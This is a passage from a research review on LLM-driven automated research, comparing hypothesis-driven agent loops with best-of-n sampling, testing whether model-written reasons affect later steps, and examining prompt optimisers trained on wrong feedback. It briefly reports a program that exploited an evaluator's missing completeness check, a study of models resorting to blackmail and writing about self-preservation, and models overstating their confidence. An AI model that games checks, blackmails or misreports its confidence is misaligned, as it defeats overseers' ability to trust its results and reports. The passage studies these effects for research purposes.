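where κₙ is the expected largest of n independent standard normal draws, as in the calculation for agent designs. κ₁₅ is 1.74, so 15 independent draws gain 1.74σ from selection. If ρ is 0.75, the gain falls by half, to 0.87σ, and the loop's average candidate has to be 0.87σ better just to break even. The August version describes a mechanism that could have this effect. A model that reads its own history tends to continue with the approach it finds there, which is why Smith kept the history from the Kuhn agent. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the framework's low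 score, and the length of the prompt or the effort spent on forms could also have contributed.

### Predicted ranges as a check on the reasons

The agent's numerical predictions are a more direct check on its reasons, because if it understands why a change should help, it should also have some idea of how much it should help. Between 32% and 61% of the results fell inside the predicted ranges.

The agent's calibration is hard to judge because Smith doesn't state what level of confidence the ranges were supposed to have. The agent was badly overconfident if it meant them to contain the result 90% of the time, but roughly right if it meant 50%. An agent can also raise its share of hits by giving wider ranges, since a range from 0 to 1 always contains the score.

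Statisticians avoid both problems by fixing the confidence level in advance and charging for width as well as misses. For a range from l to u that should contain the result x with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the range),

and lower is better. Suppose the last program scored 0.80, and the agent gives an 80% range of 0.81 to 0.83 for the next one. The result is 0.79. The width costs 0.02 and the miss costs 10 × 0.02, for a total of 0.22. A simple rule that always predicts "the last score plus or minus 0.03" would have paid only 0.06. Over many rounds, the agent's hypotheses should lead to lower scores than such a rule if they contain real information about the effect of each change. If reconciliation builds understanding, the agent's advantage should also grow as the run goes on.

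As with the finance agent's formulas, a correct prediction wouldn't confirm the mechanism, since an agent that expects a small gain from every change will often be right. The prediction for CTCF was more informative because it named the protein that should benefit. That prediction failed, which counts against the hypothesis, but the agent then fitted its explanation to a result it had already seen. The explanation needs its own prediction, such as that long motifs will stop losing points when real stretches of the genome replace the shuffled controls.

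### A near-tie on held-out data

On a held-out benchmark, the best program from the loops scored 0.877 and the best single draw scored 0.876. DALE, the product of the original two-month project, scored about the same. A single attempt by the language model, with no hypothesis to test and no feedback, had therefore produced a program about as good as the search's best.

Smith also found that selection alone can overfit the training score. This is the winner's curse again, but here the luck comes from which proteins are in the training set. Rerunning a program can't reveal the overfitting, because a deterministic program always gets the same score on the same data.

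DALE's results give a rough idea of how much the best training score overstates performance. Its lead over STREME averaged 0.039 but varied between proteins with a standard deviation of about 0.08. On 15 proteins, the number used in the original search, a comparison between two such programs has a standard error of about 0.02. If 15 programs were equally good and differed from one another this much, the best training score would be about 0.026 too high on average. The overstatement would be smaller if the programs were more alike. A loop adds another risk, because the agent sees which training proteins scored poorly and can write code that suits those proteins in particular.

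The near-tie is limited evidence against the minimal-prompt loop because it compares only one winner from each side. We can't tell from it whether a typical run of the loop would also tie with a typical best of 15. The benchmark may also be too coarse to detect a small difference. In the August comparison on 53 proteins with genomic controls, the 95% interval for DALE's lead over STREME ran from 0.010 to 0.046.

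### Sampling, selection and remixing

Smith concludes that automated research of this kind is "sampling, selection, and remixing", and that agents "do not reason their way past what training placed in the weights". The first claim fits the full framework well, since any benefit from its hypotheses was too small to make up for the framework's disadvantages. The second goes far beyond what the experiment shows.

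The main difficulty is the minimal-prompt loop, which scored 0.890 in training, 0.044 above the expected best of 15 draws, so something besides independent sampling and selection helped it. The loop reworks earlier programs, but calling that "remixing" doesn't distinguish blind recombination from reading the results and fixing what went wrong, as a person might.

The prompt may also be responsible. Smith never drew an independent pool with the minimal prompt. If single draws from that prompt are better than those from the prompt used for the pool, the loop may have added little. Drawing programs with the minimal prompt and computing their expected best of 15 would settle this, and would take much less compute than Smith's experiment.

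With only ten runs per arm, the test could also have missed real differences. For an 80% chance of detection, two arms have to differ by about 1.3 times the standard deviation between runs, or about two standard deviations after correcting for all 45 possible pairs of arms. So the failure of seven arms to beat the draws doesn't show that they were no better. The winner's curse applies to the arms too. If all ten were equally good, the highest average would be about half a standard deviation too high, although the minimal prompt was a natural baseline and not an arbitrary winner.

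The comparison also involved only one model, one problem and one author. The original search used Z.ai's GLM-4.7, which was not among the strongest models in late 2026. Motif discovery suits sampling because researchers have published methods for it for three decades, and two of DALE's main components are standard techniques that a model could have learned about in training. If a single draw succeeds with probability p, n draws contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 15 draws, this is 96% when p is 0.2 but only 14% when p is 0.01. On problems where nearly every first attempt fails, the filter may have nothing good to select, and a loop that improves on partial successes is more useful.

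Smith also takes the results as support for code evolution, which relies on populations and external selection. The results support external selection, but simple baselines matched ShinkaEvolve without its elaborate population rules.

### Loops that beat sampling

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where first attempts nearly always fail. Its system, LIMEN, designs what a learning agent can observe and what it gets rewarded for. On two puzzle tasks, 30 independent designs averaged success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%, while the best designs from LIMEN's loop reached 97% and 76%. Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the gap, but even the best of the 30 fell far short of the loop's best on these tasks and on two robotics tasks. Thirty independent designs are a fair control only for a search that tries about 30.

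*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares best-of-n with a search that builds on earlier results, using the same number of samples for each. GPT-5 wrote batches of 80 proposals for training a small language model faster, and the search did better after the first batch. On single problems, either approach can do better. *LLM4LLM* (2026) had GPT-5.4 write fast programs for graphics chips. Ten independent samples produced the better program for one problem, and repairing a faulty first attempt produced the better program for another.

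These loops show that feedback can help, but not whether stated hypotheses do. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined how agents use evidence in tasks that require testing hypotheses. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records of their work, and revised a belief because a test had refuted it in only 26%. This held for every kind of surrounding software tested. An agent that fills in a form with a reconciliation field may therefore write about a failed prediction without changing its beliefs.

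The results in *EvoSCM* (2026) support the opposite conclusion. Its agents keep their hypotheses in an explicit causal model that links each hypothesis to its predictions and evidence. In three domains, these agents gave more accurate explanations and predictions than baseline agents and existing evolution methods. The causal models also helped when they were passed to different language models, which suggests that the causal models contained usable knowledge about the problem. Smith's agent, by contrast, wrote its notes in ordinary prose, and the software kept only the last ten entries.

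Newer models may also make better use of results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), researchers shuffled the results an agent received from its earlier experiments, so that they no longer matched its actions. The agent did about as well as before, so it can't have been relying on the results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) removed the labels that told models which of their chosen experiments had succeeded, and every model tested did worse. Smith's finding could therefore change with a different model.

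### Equal-budget sampling as a control

Smith's experiment suggests that researchers should compare any system that explains its own success with best-of-n sampling at an equal budget before crediting its reasons. Both methods should use the same model and give it the same information about the task, and researchers should test the winning program from each on held-out data. If the system doesn't beat sampling, it has no advantage for its reasons to explain. Its statements about why the winning program works may still be true, but testing them would require ablating parts of the program.

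If the system does win, the reasons are only one possible cause. Further comparisons can separate them from the others:

| Comparison | What it tests | Smith's training scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework against best-of-n | Whether the whole system beats sampling | 0.794 against about 0.846 |
| Loop against best-of-n with the same prompt | Whether feedback and revision help | Missing for the minimal prompt (0.890 in the loop) |
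| Full framework against the minimal loop | Whether the framework, including its hypotheses, helps | 0.794 against 0.890 |
| Loop with its own reasons against the same loop with replaced reasons | Whether the content of the reasons matters | Not tested |

The third comparison removes the hypotheses along with everything else in the framework, so it can't show that the hypotheses caused the harm. The last comparison replaces only the rationale and keeps the amount of text the same.

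Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, separate the parts of a similar loop more carefully. Their system predicts how mutations affect a protein, starting with 96 laboratory measurements (one plate) and adding 96 in each of six rounds. A language model, Claude Opus 5, reads a report on the predictor's errors, edits its settings and chooses how to select the next measurements. Zeng and Luo replayed this process on 36 existing datasets and compared it with a system that made random edits of similar size.

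The full system ranked unseen mutations no better than random edits did. The difference was −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale (95% interval −0.034 to 0.018). Zeng and Luo had decided beforehand to treat differences smaller than 0.02 as negligible. Because the interval extends below −0.02, they don't claim that the two systems are equivalent. A similar margin would help Smith's comparisons distinguish a failure to find an advantage from evidence that any advantage is too small to matter.

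In Zeng and Luo's exploratory results, some of the model's suggestions were useful, but there was no sign that reflecting on feedback made them better. When the measurements were selected at random and the model edited only the predictor, its edits improved the ranking by 0.043 over no edits. The full system also found more of the best mutations than random edits did. But repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation in the first round, although someone who read the six rounds of diagnosis and revision would probably have expected one.

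The size of the budget can also change which method does best. Oved and colleagues ran three code-evolution methods 40 times each on several tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud services, the method that came last with one run came first with forty. A comparison at a single budget can therefore favour the wrong method, so reporting results at several budgets is safer.

More attempts also raise the chance that one of them scores well by exploiting a fault in the test. On a scheduling task, two of the 40 runs of one method produced a program that scheduled only one transaction out of every hundred. The evaluator did not check that the schedule was complete, so the program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Best-of-n and a loop would both keep such a program, so someone has to read the winning code before using its score to judge either method.

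## A word search in which every stated reason was checked

Smith's experiment did not compare a loop that used the agent's own reasons with the same loop using other text in their place. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) made that comparison in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, using a search for hidden words. The game grades every guess exactly, so they could also check how well the model judged its own proposals.

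### A guess, a rank and a reason

The online game Contexto hides a target word and ranks its vocabulary by how similar each word's typical contexts are to the target's. A player who guesses a word learns its exact rank. The target has rank 1, and the worst guess in these experiments had rank 79,552.

In the search, a candidate is a category, such as "types of plants", with three words that fit it. Its score is the best rank among its new words. A run starts with 15 candidates and keeps the best five. In each round, a language model writes a variant of each of the five and combines the top two into a sixth new candidate. The changes range from small, such as "types of plants" to "woody plants", to large, such as "types of plants" to "outdoor environments". The filter then compares all the candidates so far and keeps the best five as parents for the next round. The run ends when a word matches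 the target or after 50 rounds.

With each candidate, the model also reports which words in the prompt it relied on, gives a reason in a sentence or two, and states the probability that its best word will rank in the top 100. None of this affects the filter. In one case, where the target was "fever", the model stated a probability of 0.8, but its best word ranked 5,053rd.

The prompt asks for the words first and the reason afterwards, in the same reply. A language model writes from left to right, so the written reason cannot have influenced the words before it, though it might still correctly describe what led the model to them. The reason can affect the search only in a later round, when the software copies a parent's reason into the prompt that asks for a changed version of that parent.

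### Stated chances and actual ranks

Pan and colleagues ran the search with three fairly small models, five times for each of ten target words.

| Model | Average stated chance of top 100 | Actual rate | Ratio | Correlation of confidence with rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 | −0.23 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 | −0.21 |

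All three were too optimistic at every level of stated confidence. Gemma-4 best distinguished its better guesses from its worse ones. Low ranks are good, so a more negative correlation is better. But its probabilities were the furthest off, by 63 percentage points on average. An overseer who has the past ranks can correct for consistent overconfidence and read Gemma-4's 75% as roughly 12%, but no such correction helps when the stated probabilities don't separate good guesses from bad ones.

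The ratios probably overstate the problem. The prompt asked for the chance that the best of the proposed words would reach the top 100, but Pan and colleagues graded only the first word that received a rank. If the other two words are no better than the first, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is at most three times the rate in the table, or 22% to 37%. The models would then still have overstated their chances by a factor of at least 1.6 to 3.1. Qwen-3 also played 25 games without the evolutionary loop. It proposed one word at a time in these games, so the first word was also the best, and its stated chances were about 42 points too high on average.

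### Swapping the inherited reasons

Pan and colleagues tested whether a parent's reason affects its offspring by regenerating the next candidate from 754 recorded steps under four conditions. The prompt contained the parent's real reason, an unrelated one, filler of the same length, or nothing in its place, and was otherwise unchanged.

The filler is included because language models react to more than content. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of feedback to small code-writing models, points out that an apparent gain may come from a longer prompt, a different format or an extra attempt. If real reasons did better than an empty space but no better than filler, their content would have contributed nothing.

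The model picks words partly at random, so individual results varied widely. Only about a quarter of the differences were smaller than 250 ranks. Pan and colleagues therefore used the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which averages every pair of differences and takes the median of those averages. A few extreme steps have little effect on this estimate.

| What replaced the real reason | Estimated effect of keeping the real reason | 95% interval | Largest benefit within the interval |
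|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated reason | 73 ranks worse | 5 better to 477 worse | 5 ranks |
| Filler of the same length | No difference | 242 better to 138 worse | 242 ranks |
| Nothing | 50 ranks worse | 0 to 279 worse | None |

None of the estimates favours the real reasons. Taken together, the intervals rule out a typical benefit of more than about 250 ranks, and two of the three rule out all but a very small benefit. Some harm remains possible.

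The estimate pools words at very different ranks, although a gain of 250 ranks matters far more for a word ranked 300th than for one ranked 5,000th. It also describes a typical step, so these figures would hardly show it if a good reason saved a failing search in one step out of twenty.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the reasons changed which words the model proposed. Whatever replaced the real reason, the model's first word matched the one it proposed with the real reason in 15% to 16% of steps. But they don't report how often two attempts with the real reason agree. If those agreed 40% of the time, the reasons would be influencing the choice of words without improving the ranks.

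Switching off the reports altogether had no detectable effect either. Qwen-3 solved all 25 games both with and without them, in similar numbers of rounds and guesses. Zeng and Luo got a similar result in their protein experiments, where replacing the model's diagnostic report with a bare score changed its average ranking performance by only 0.0006.

The inherited reasons may have had so little effect because of the prompt's design. The prompt for a changed candidate already contains the parent's category, the words tried, and the best of them with its rank. The model wrote the parent's reason before the game ranked those words, so a later prompt that includes a reason why "fever" might be near some category also shows how near the best guess came. A reason containing information that the rest of the prompt lacked might have had more influence.

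### Why selection did not improve the reports

The filter does not use the reports, but they could still become more accurate over a run. Farmers who select cows only for milk yield also change traits correlated with it. Similarly, candidates with good words might tend to have accurate reports and pass that accuracy on.

Both parts of that sentence have to hold. Let μ be the average accuracy of the reports, and suppose that a parent with accuracy p has offspring with an expected accuracy of μ + b(p − μ). The number b measures how strongly offspring resemble their parents. If the parents that the filter keeps are more accurate than average by S, their offspring will have an average accuracy of μ + bS, so

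improvement per round = b × S.

If the kept parents are 5 points more accurate than average (S) and offspring inherit 40% of that difference (b), accuracy rises by 2 points a round. Accuracy does not rise if b is zero, because accurate parents then have average offspring, or if S is zero, because the filter then keeps accurate and inaccurate reporters alike.

S is hard to measure because a filter that keeps the best words can appear to select for accurate reports even when every report is the same. If a model always states a 70% chance that its word will reach the top 100, it is off by 30 points when the word does and by 70 points when it doesn't. Pan and colleagues therefore shuffled the stated chances among comparable candidates, left the outcomes alone, and tested whether the real gap between kept and dropped candidates stood out from the shuffled ones. Over 1,214 selection events, it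 did not. The p-value was 0.71 for the error in the stated probability and 0.25 for a coarser forecast of whether the model's best word would land in the top 10, the top 100, the top 500 or beyond.

Accuracy also did not pass from parents to offspring. Over 1,018 pairs, the correlations were −0.02 and 0.06, neither distinguishable from chance. This is expected from the design, because the same unchanged model writes every report, and the offspring's prompt includes the listed words and the reason from the parent's report but not the stated probability or a grade for it.

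Selection did improve the words themselves. Pan and colleagues replaced the filter with random draws on three of the targets. On one of them, random draws solved one of five runs and needed a median of 1,828 guesses, while the filter solved all five with a median of 446. The accuracy of the reports did not change detectably under either rule.

Pan and colleagues warn that rewarding accurate reports, an obvious remedy, would make the stated chance a target, and that a probability optimised in this way is an output of the system and no longer a report about it. For instance, a model could get a perfect accuracy score by proposing hopeless words and giving each a chance of zero. Pan and colleagues suggest hiding the grading of the reports from the model or grading reports on held-out proposals, but they tested neither idea. Filters that score the written reasoning face the same difficulty.

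### Reasons written before the action

Pan and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasons passed from parent to offspring in this one game, with three models of similar size and exact feedback. They note that a reason written before an action might well guide it. Other researchers have swapped such reasons and often found large effects.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. They showed it the map from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning it had written for another, where it had made a different move. The model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the other decision, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the map shown.

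In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to decide whether to move files that might be locked. They never moved a locked file when using their own reasoning. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for an unlocked file, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and another in 41 of 104. Editing only the sentences about the lock changed what the agent did in only one case, so the agents seem to follow the overall plan in the text rather than any single statement.

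The strength of this influence depends on training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test in which a model chose between two actions after reading a plausible but wrong argument for the worse one. The original model followed the argument in 82% of cases. After it was trained to compare actions, it did so in 28%.

Reasoning written before an action can also fail to affect it in a sensible way. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a robot that writes its reasoning before it moves. When the researchers reversed the stated choice of action, the gripper's approach changed by 0.1 millimetres on average, and gibberish disrupted the robot more than the reversed instruction did.

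A particular reason may not affect the action even when the reasoning as a whole does. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail and sometimes writes about preserving itself. They regenerated the text after such sentences many times and found that the sentences had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail. An overseer therefore can't assume that a reason caused an action just because the model wrote the reason first.

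### Searches that written text improves

Text does help in some evolutionary searches, where it usually comes before the candidate it should guide. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) evolved programs that land a simulated spacecraft or drive a racing car. Their system, MLES, uses a format from *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) in which the model describes a new program in a sentence, called a "thought", before writing the code. Later prompts show the parents' thoughts next to their code.

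When Hu and colleagues removed the thoughts, the average score fell by 4.75% on the landing task and 10.04% on the racing task. Their setup differs from Pan and colleagues' in content as well as in the order of writing. A thought summarises what a program does, which may help a model make sense of a page of code, but a list of three words needs no summary.

The evidence from MLES is fairly weak, however. Each variant had only three runs, the scores come from the same tasks that guided the search, and no variant replaced the thoughts with filler. On the racing task, removing any of the other components Hu and colleagues tested also lowered the score by 10% to 16%, so the drop from removing the thoughts may be due more to the fragility of the full system than to the thoughts themselves.

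Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, found that evolving descriptions along with programs made their search worse. They were looking for codes that let a receiver recover a message after some of its bits are lost. The descriptions grew more abstract from round to round, and the models, clearly influenced by the inherited text, attempted ideas that they couldn't program. With the smallest model, 71% of programs failed to run, compared with 14% when the search evolved code alone. With the largest, 40% failed, compared with 22%.

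In *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2027), a system for evolving rules for trading futures, by contrast, the text is the candidate itself. The system stores each rule as a description in English. A language model changes the description and then translates it into code, which the system tests on past prices. Replacing the description would change the program by design, so there is no separate rationale to test.

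Siper and colleagues compared ELMER, which makes its changes in English, with a version that makes them directly in code. Both used the same base model, training examples and training method. Each version was scored by Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility), and the researchers measured the area under the curve of the best score so far over 1,000 evaluations. The English version's area was larger by 58.2 (95% interval 2.3 to 123.9), which is an average lead of about 0.06 in the Sharpe ratio. Among changes that altered a rule's behaviour by a similar small or moderate amount, those made in English also generally preserved more of the parent rule's score. These results support making changes in English, but they aren't evidence about whether explanations of those changes are true.

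A search can also improve a lot when the model criticises old candidates before writing a new one. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, which evolves answers to planning problems such as a trip with a budget and fixed dates. The model first analyses the existing plans as a "critic", then writes a revised plan as the "author". On 180 travel problems, the success rate was 46.1% without the critic and 71.1% with it. Extra instructions for the critic raised the rate to 76.1%, and adding written feedback from the program that checks the plans to the prompts raised it to 91.1%.

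Here the criticism can affect the plan because the author reads it first. The 25-point gain on 180 problems is too large to be chance, but the critic also gives the model more text to work with and more computation per plan. Lee and colleagues didn't try an irrelevant critique of the same length, so the comparison shows that the step helps but not that the criticisms are correct. The checker's feedback is easier to interpret because it gives the model a list of the requirements a plan has broken.

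In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared feedback loops that build on the best candidate so far with loops that return to the original each time. Building on the best candidate raised accuracy by an average of 0.238 across seven tasks. It did so even though the software passed on no rationale, because the improved candidate already contained most of the information gained from the search. Building on the best candidate with just four raw errors shown per round worked better than returning to the original with a summary of every error.

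Text made a large difference when it supplied a fact the candidate lacked. One of Yang and Shi's tasks was to write a prompt for sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories, whose names appeared only in the error messages. When they added a sentence telling the model to copy such facts into the new prompt, accuracy rose from 0.372 to 0.856. On a second task, where the original prompt already listed all the answer options, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 0.061.

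## Prompt improvement from wrong feedback

In the word search, replacing the inherited reasons made no detectable difference, while replacing the filter with random draws made the search much slower. Experiments on improving prompts show why we can't infer that the filter is responsible for a search's progress whenever the reasons have no effect.

The prompts here are instructions, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question", that a program sends to a model with every question. A better prompt can raise accuracy without changing the model.

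### Criticism as a gradient

Engineers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. The network has adjustable numbers θ and produces an output ŷ, and a loss L measures how wrong ŷ is. The chain rule gives the effect of θ on the loss, and each training step moves θ in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a step size α:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂ŷ)(∂ŷ/∂θ), θ′ = θ − α ∂L/∂θ.

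Some prompt optimisers, including TextGrad (published in *Nature* in 2025), treat the prompt as θ and call a model's criticism a "textual gradient". Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested how far such criticism behaves like a gradient in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025).

| Gradient descent | Textual version |
|---|---|
| Loss L | A text that puts the model's answer next to the correct one |
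| ∂L/∂ŷ | A model writes how the answer should change |
| ∂L/∂θ | The model turns this into advice on how the prompt should change |
| New value θ′ | The model rewrites the prompt to follow the advice |

The criticism and advice are rationales written before the new prompt. The naive version adopts every rewrite. The validated version writes several new prompts, tests them on a separate set of questions, and keeps the best one only if it beats the current prompt.

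### Correct, wrong and missing answers

If textual criticism works like a gradient, wrong answers in the loss should ruin the result, just as wrong labels push a network's weights in the wrong direction. Melcer and colleagues ran the procedure with correct answers, wrong answers and no answers. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of questions: expert-level science (GPQA Diamond), puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with invented operators. To make wrong answers, they replaced each correct science answer with the next option, chose puzzle answers at random, and added a random whole number from −10 to 10 to each arithmetic result.

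Each run used 30 training questions in ten batches of three. There were 30 naive runs and five validated runs of each configuration, and the validated runs chose among three new prompts per batch.

Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy on unseen questions in any of 12 comparisons, and the smallest p-value was 0.20. Missing answers significantly reduced accuracy only in the naive runs on Web of Lies. One possible reason is that the model often answers "unknown" instead of solving these puzzles. A random answer still indicates that a more definite answer was expected, but with no answer the model may treat "unknown" as correct.

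Validation also brought no significant gain over naive runs in any of 24 comparisons. Runs that learned from wrong answers and accepted every rewrite had neither sound criticism nor a filter, yet they did not do detectably worse than naive runs with correct answers. Showing that a rationale had no effect therefore doesn't prove that the filter caused the improvement, because a third cause can produce it.

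The validated runs provide very little evidence about whether wrong answers hurt, and the naive runs provide more. Melcer and colleagues calculated that comparing correct with wrong answers had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between runs) in the naive runs, but only a 12% chance in the validated ones. With five runs on each side, the ten results can be divided into two groups in 252 ways, and only the three most lopsided in favour of correct answers would have counted as significant.

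Each test of validation itself had an 18% chance of detecting a large effect. If validation had helped that much in all eight configurations on a dataset, at least one test would probably have detected it. The tests could easily have missed a moderate benefit, or one limited to a few configurations.

### What the rewriting model contributes

Melcer and colleagues think the procedure most likely improves prompts by adding general advice on format and method. The new prompts tell the model to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", or to be concise so that it doesn't reach the length limit. They rarely contain anything learned from a particular question. A model can give such advice even if the answers it has seen are wrong.

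The researchers' other tests mostly support this. Rewording the original prompt without changing its meaning didn't help. Asking the model to improve the prompt, without showing it any questions, raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic questions. Procedures that also showed it answers and feedback did better than this on the arithmetic questions and, in naive runs, on the puzzles. So part of the gain comes from the model's general knowledge of prompts, and another part from seeing examples of the task. Even when the researchers extended training on wrong answers to 100 batches, the system never learned to reproduce those answers, whereas a network trained by gradient descent would have.

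Feedback based on a wrong answer can also contain correct observations, such as that a response broke off before the end. In a related test, *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of the success signals. Feedback on individual turns of the conversation, which did not depend on those signals, partly made up for the errors.

General advice doesn't help on every task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared successive prompts from several optimisers. On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with accuracy gains about 6 points larger. Edits that added redundant material were associated with changes in accuracy about 6 points worse. Only these two of 60 associations remained significant after correction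 for multiple testing, and the data are observational, so the edits may not have caused the differences.

### A false rule that raised accuracy

Melcer and colleagues traced one very successful Web of Lies prompt to its origin. They tested its eight sections separately, and the third stood out. That section told the model never to accept "unknown" too early, because "these puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

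In one run, a second model graded the answers from 0 to 100, and the true answers were used only to improve the grader's prompt. The solver had answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. The grader gave this answer 0 and wrote that all three told the truth, although the status of one of them was undetermined. The next step generalised the mistake into a claim that such puzzles always determine each person's status, and the rewritten prompt included that claim as an instruction. The claim is false, since some of the puzzles leave a person's status open.

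The instruction worked because the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown". Suppose it gives that answer to 40 of 100 puzzles and is right on four of them. If banning "unknown" makes it keep trying and it solves 15 of the other 36, it loses four correct answers and gains 15, so accuracy rises by 11 points. When the feedback contained the true answers, the prompts usually ended up with a softer, more accurate rule, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model often followed that rule only partly, gave up early and scored lower.

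The criticism's wording in this run ended up in the prompt and changed the model's behaviour, but the criticism was wrong about why the change would help. A reader who trusted it would believe that every puzzle has a definite answer and would expect the prompt to do well on a set of mostly undecidable puzzles.

### Where validation mattered

This successful prompt came from a validated run, and its configuration is the clearest exception to the finding that validation didn't help. With a grader that gave scores from 0 to 100, validated runs on Web of Lies did significantly better than naive ones, whether the training answers were correct or wrong.

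To find out why, Melcer and colleagues ran 40 new naive trials, and 15 new validated trials for each number of candidate prompts from one to five. With one candidate per batch, the filter can only block bad rewrites, and the results were not detectably better than accepting every rewrite (p = 0.44). With five candidates, they were clearly better (p = 0.0014). Most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing among more prompts, as in best-of-n. Because the trials were new, the gain is not just the result of picking a configuration that had done well by chance in earlier trials.

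The answers used for validation may matter too. In one comparison on the arithmetic questions, wrong validation answers lowered accuracy, but the test was exploratory and its p-value of 0.024 was just below the threshold of 0.025.

Melcer and colleagues tested one model and one implementation, and they expect the results may need rechecking on later models. Prompt optimisers have also changed since then.

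### GEPA with and without reflection

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written criticism with a more elaborate filter. It picks a prompt from a pool, runs it on a few training questions, and gives a model the full record of each attempt, including any error messages. The model reflects on what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those questions, GEPA tests it on the validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA finally returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

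Over six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 12.2 points, while TextGrad raised it by 6.1. Reflection isn't the only source of GEPA's gain. GEPA also chooses which prompts to revise from those that do best on at least one validation question, even if their averages are lower. When Agrawal and colleagues made it always revise the prompt with the best average, its gain on four tasks with a smaller model fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

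*Simplicity Goes Far* (Bohe Chen, 2026) tested a control without reflection. A model writes each prompt from a few random training examples, and the filter keeps the prompt that scores best on validation questions. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the control and GEPA both averaged 61.1%, up from 50.2%, although the control ran the system less than half as often. GEPA did better on one of the two mathematics tests and on HotpotQA, where the system has to combine facts from several documents (65.0% against 59.0%). The control did better on a fact-checking task and a privacy task. These are single runs with different budgets, so another comparison could easily put either method ahead on average.

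The control's validation scores were often far too high. On an instruction-following test, the winning prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on new questions. Chen attributes such gaps to the winner's curse, but that can explain only part of this one. The search scored 20 prompts on 30 questions each. If all 20 were equally good, luck would have raised the best score by about 17 points at most. Much of the 45-point gap probably arose because the validation questions were easier than the test questions.

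### When diagnosis helps

The best evidence for reflection comes from tasks that the rewriting model doesn't already know. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser that examines its failures before each rewrite and compared it with a version that saw only the overall score. GPT-4.1 Mini answered the questions in every case, and the table gives its test accuracy in percent.

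| Model that rewrote the prompt, and task | Original prompt | Only scores shown | Full diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 39.3 | 39.3 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | 39.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5, database queries | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5, insurance claims | 66.6 | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5, scheduling meetings | 51.4 | 36.1 | 71.1 |

GPT-5 hardly needed the diagnosis for HotpotQA, a public benchmark, or for database queries, a common kind of task. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that its prior knowledge covered what such tasks require, which fits Melcer and colleagues' explanation. GPT-4.1 Mini found no better prompt for HotpotQA without the diagnosis. On scheduling, a company task that GPT-5's knowledge was less likely to cover, the prompt produced without the diagnosis scored 15 points below the original. The system returns the prompt with the best training score,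 but none of the candidates was good and the one it picked didn't generalise. On a customer-support task, the system's prompts did worse than the original both with and without the diagnosis.

As with the critic in Mind Evolution, the gain doesn't show that the model's written account of the failures is correct. The gain may come from the raw records instead. On a text-classification task in *MoMHa* (2026), the search reached 41.0% accuracy when the optimiser saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw a written summary, and 57.0% when it saw full records of each attempt. Similarly, in *optimize_anything* (2026), which uses GEPA's search, 12.9% of graphics-chip programs ran at least 10% faster than a standard version without compiler errors and other diagnostics as feedback, and 32.3% did with them.

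The choice of examples can also matter. *STEVE* (2026) reports that one round of feedback on failed cases raised accuracy, while feedback on cases the model had handled correctly lowered it. But in a HotpotQA experiment in *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026), reflection on randomly chosen evidence fixed 52 test answers and broke 14, while reflection on carefully chosen evidence fixed 54 and broke nine. Careful selection therefore mainly prevented broken answers. It added few fixes, probably because reflecting on any evidence tends to reveal that the answers should be more precise in form.

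### Results on newer models

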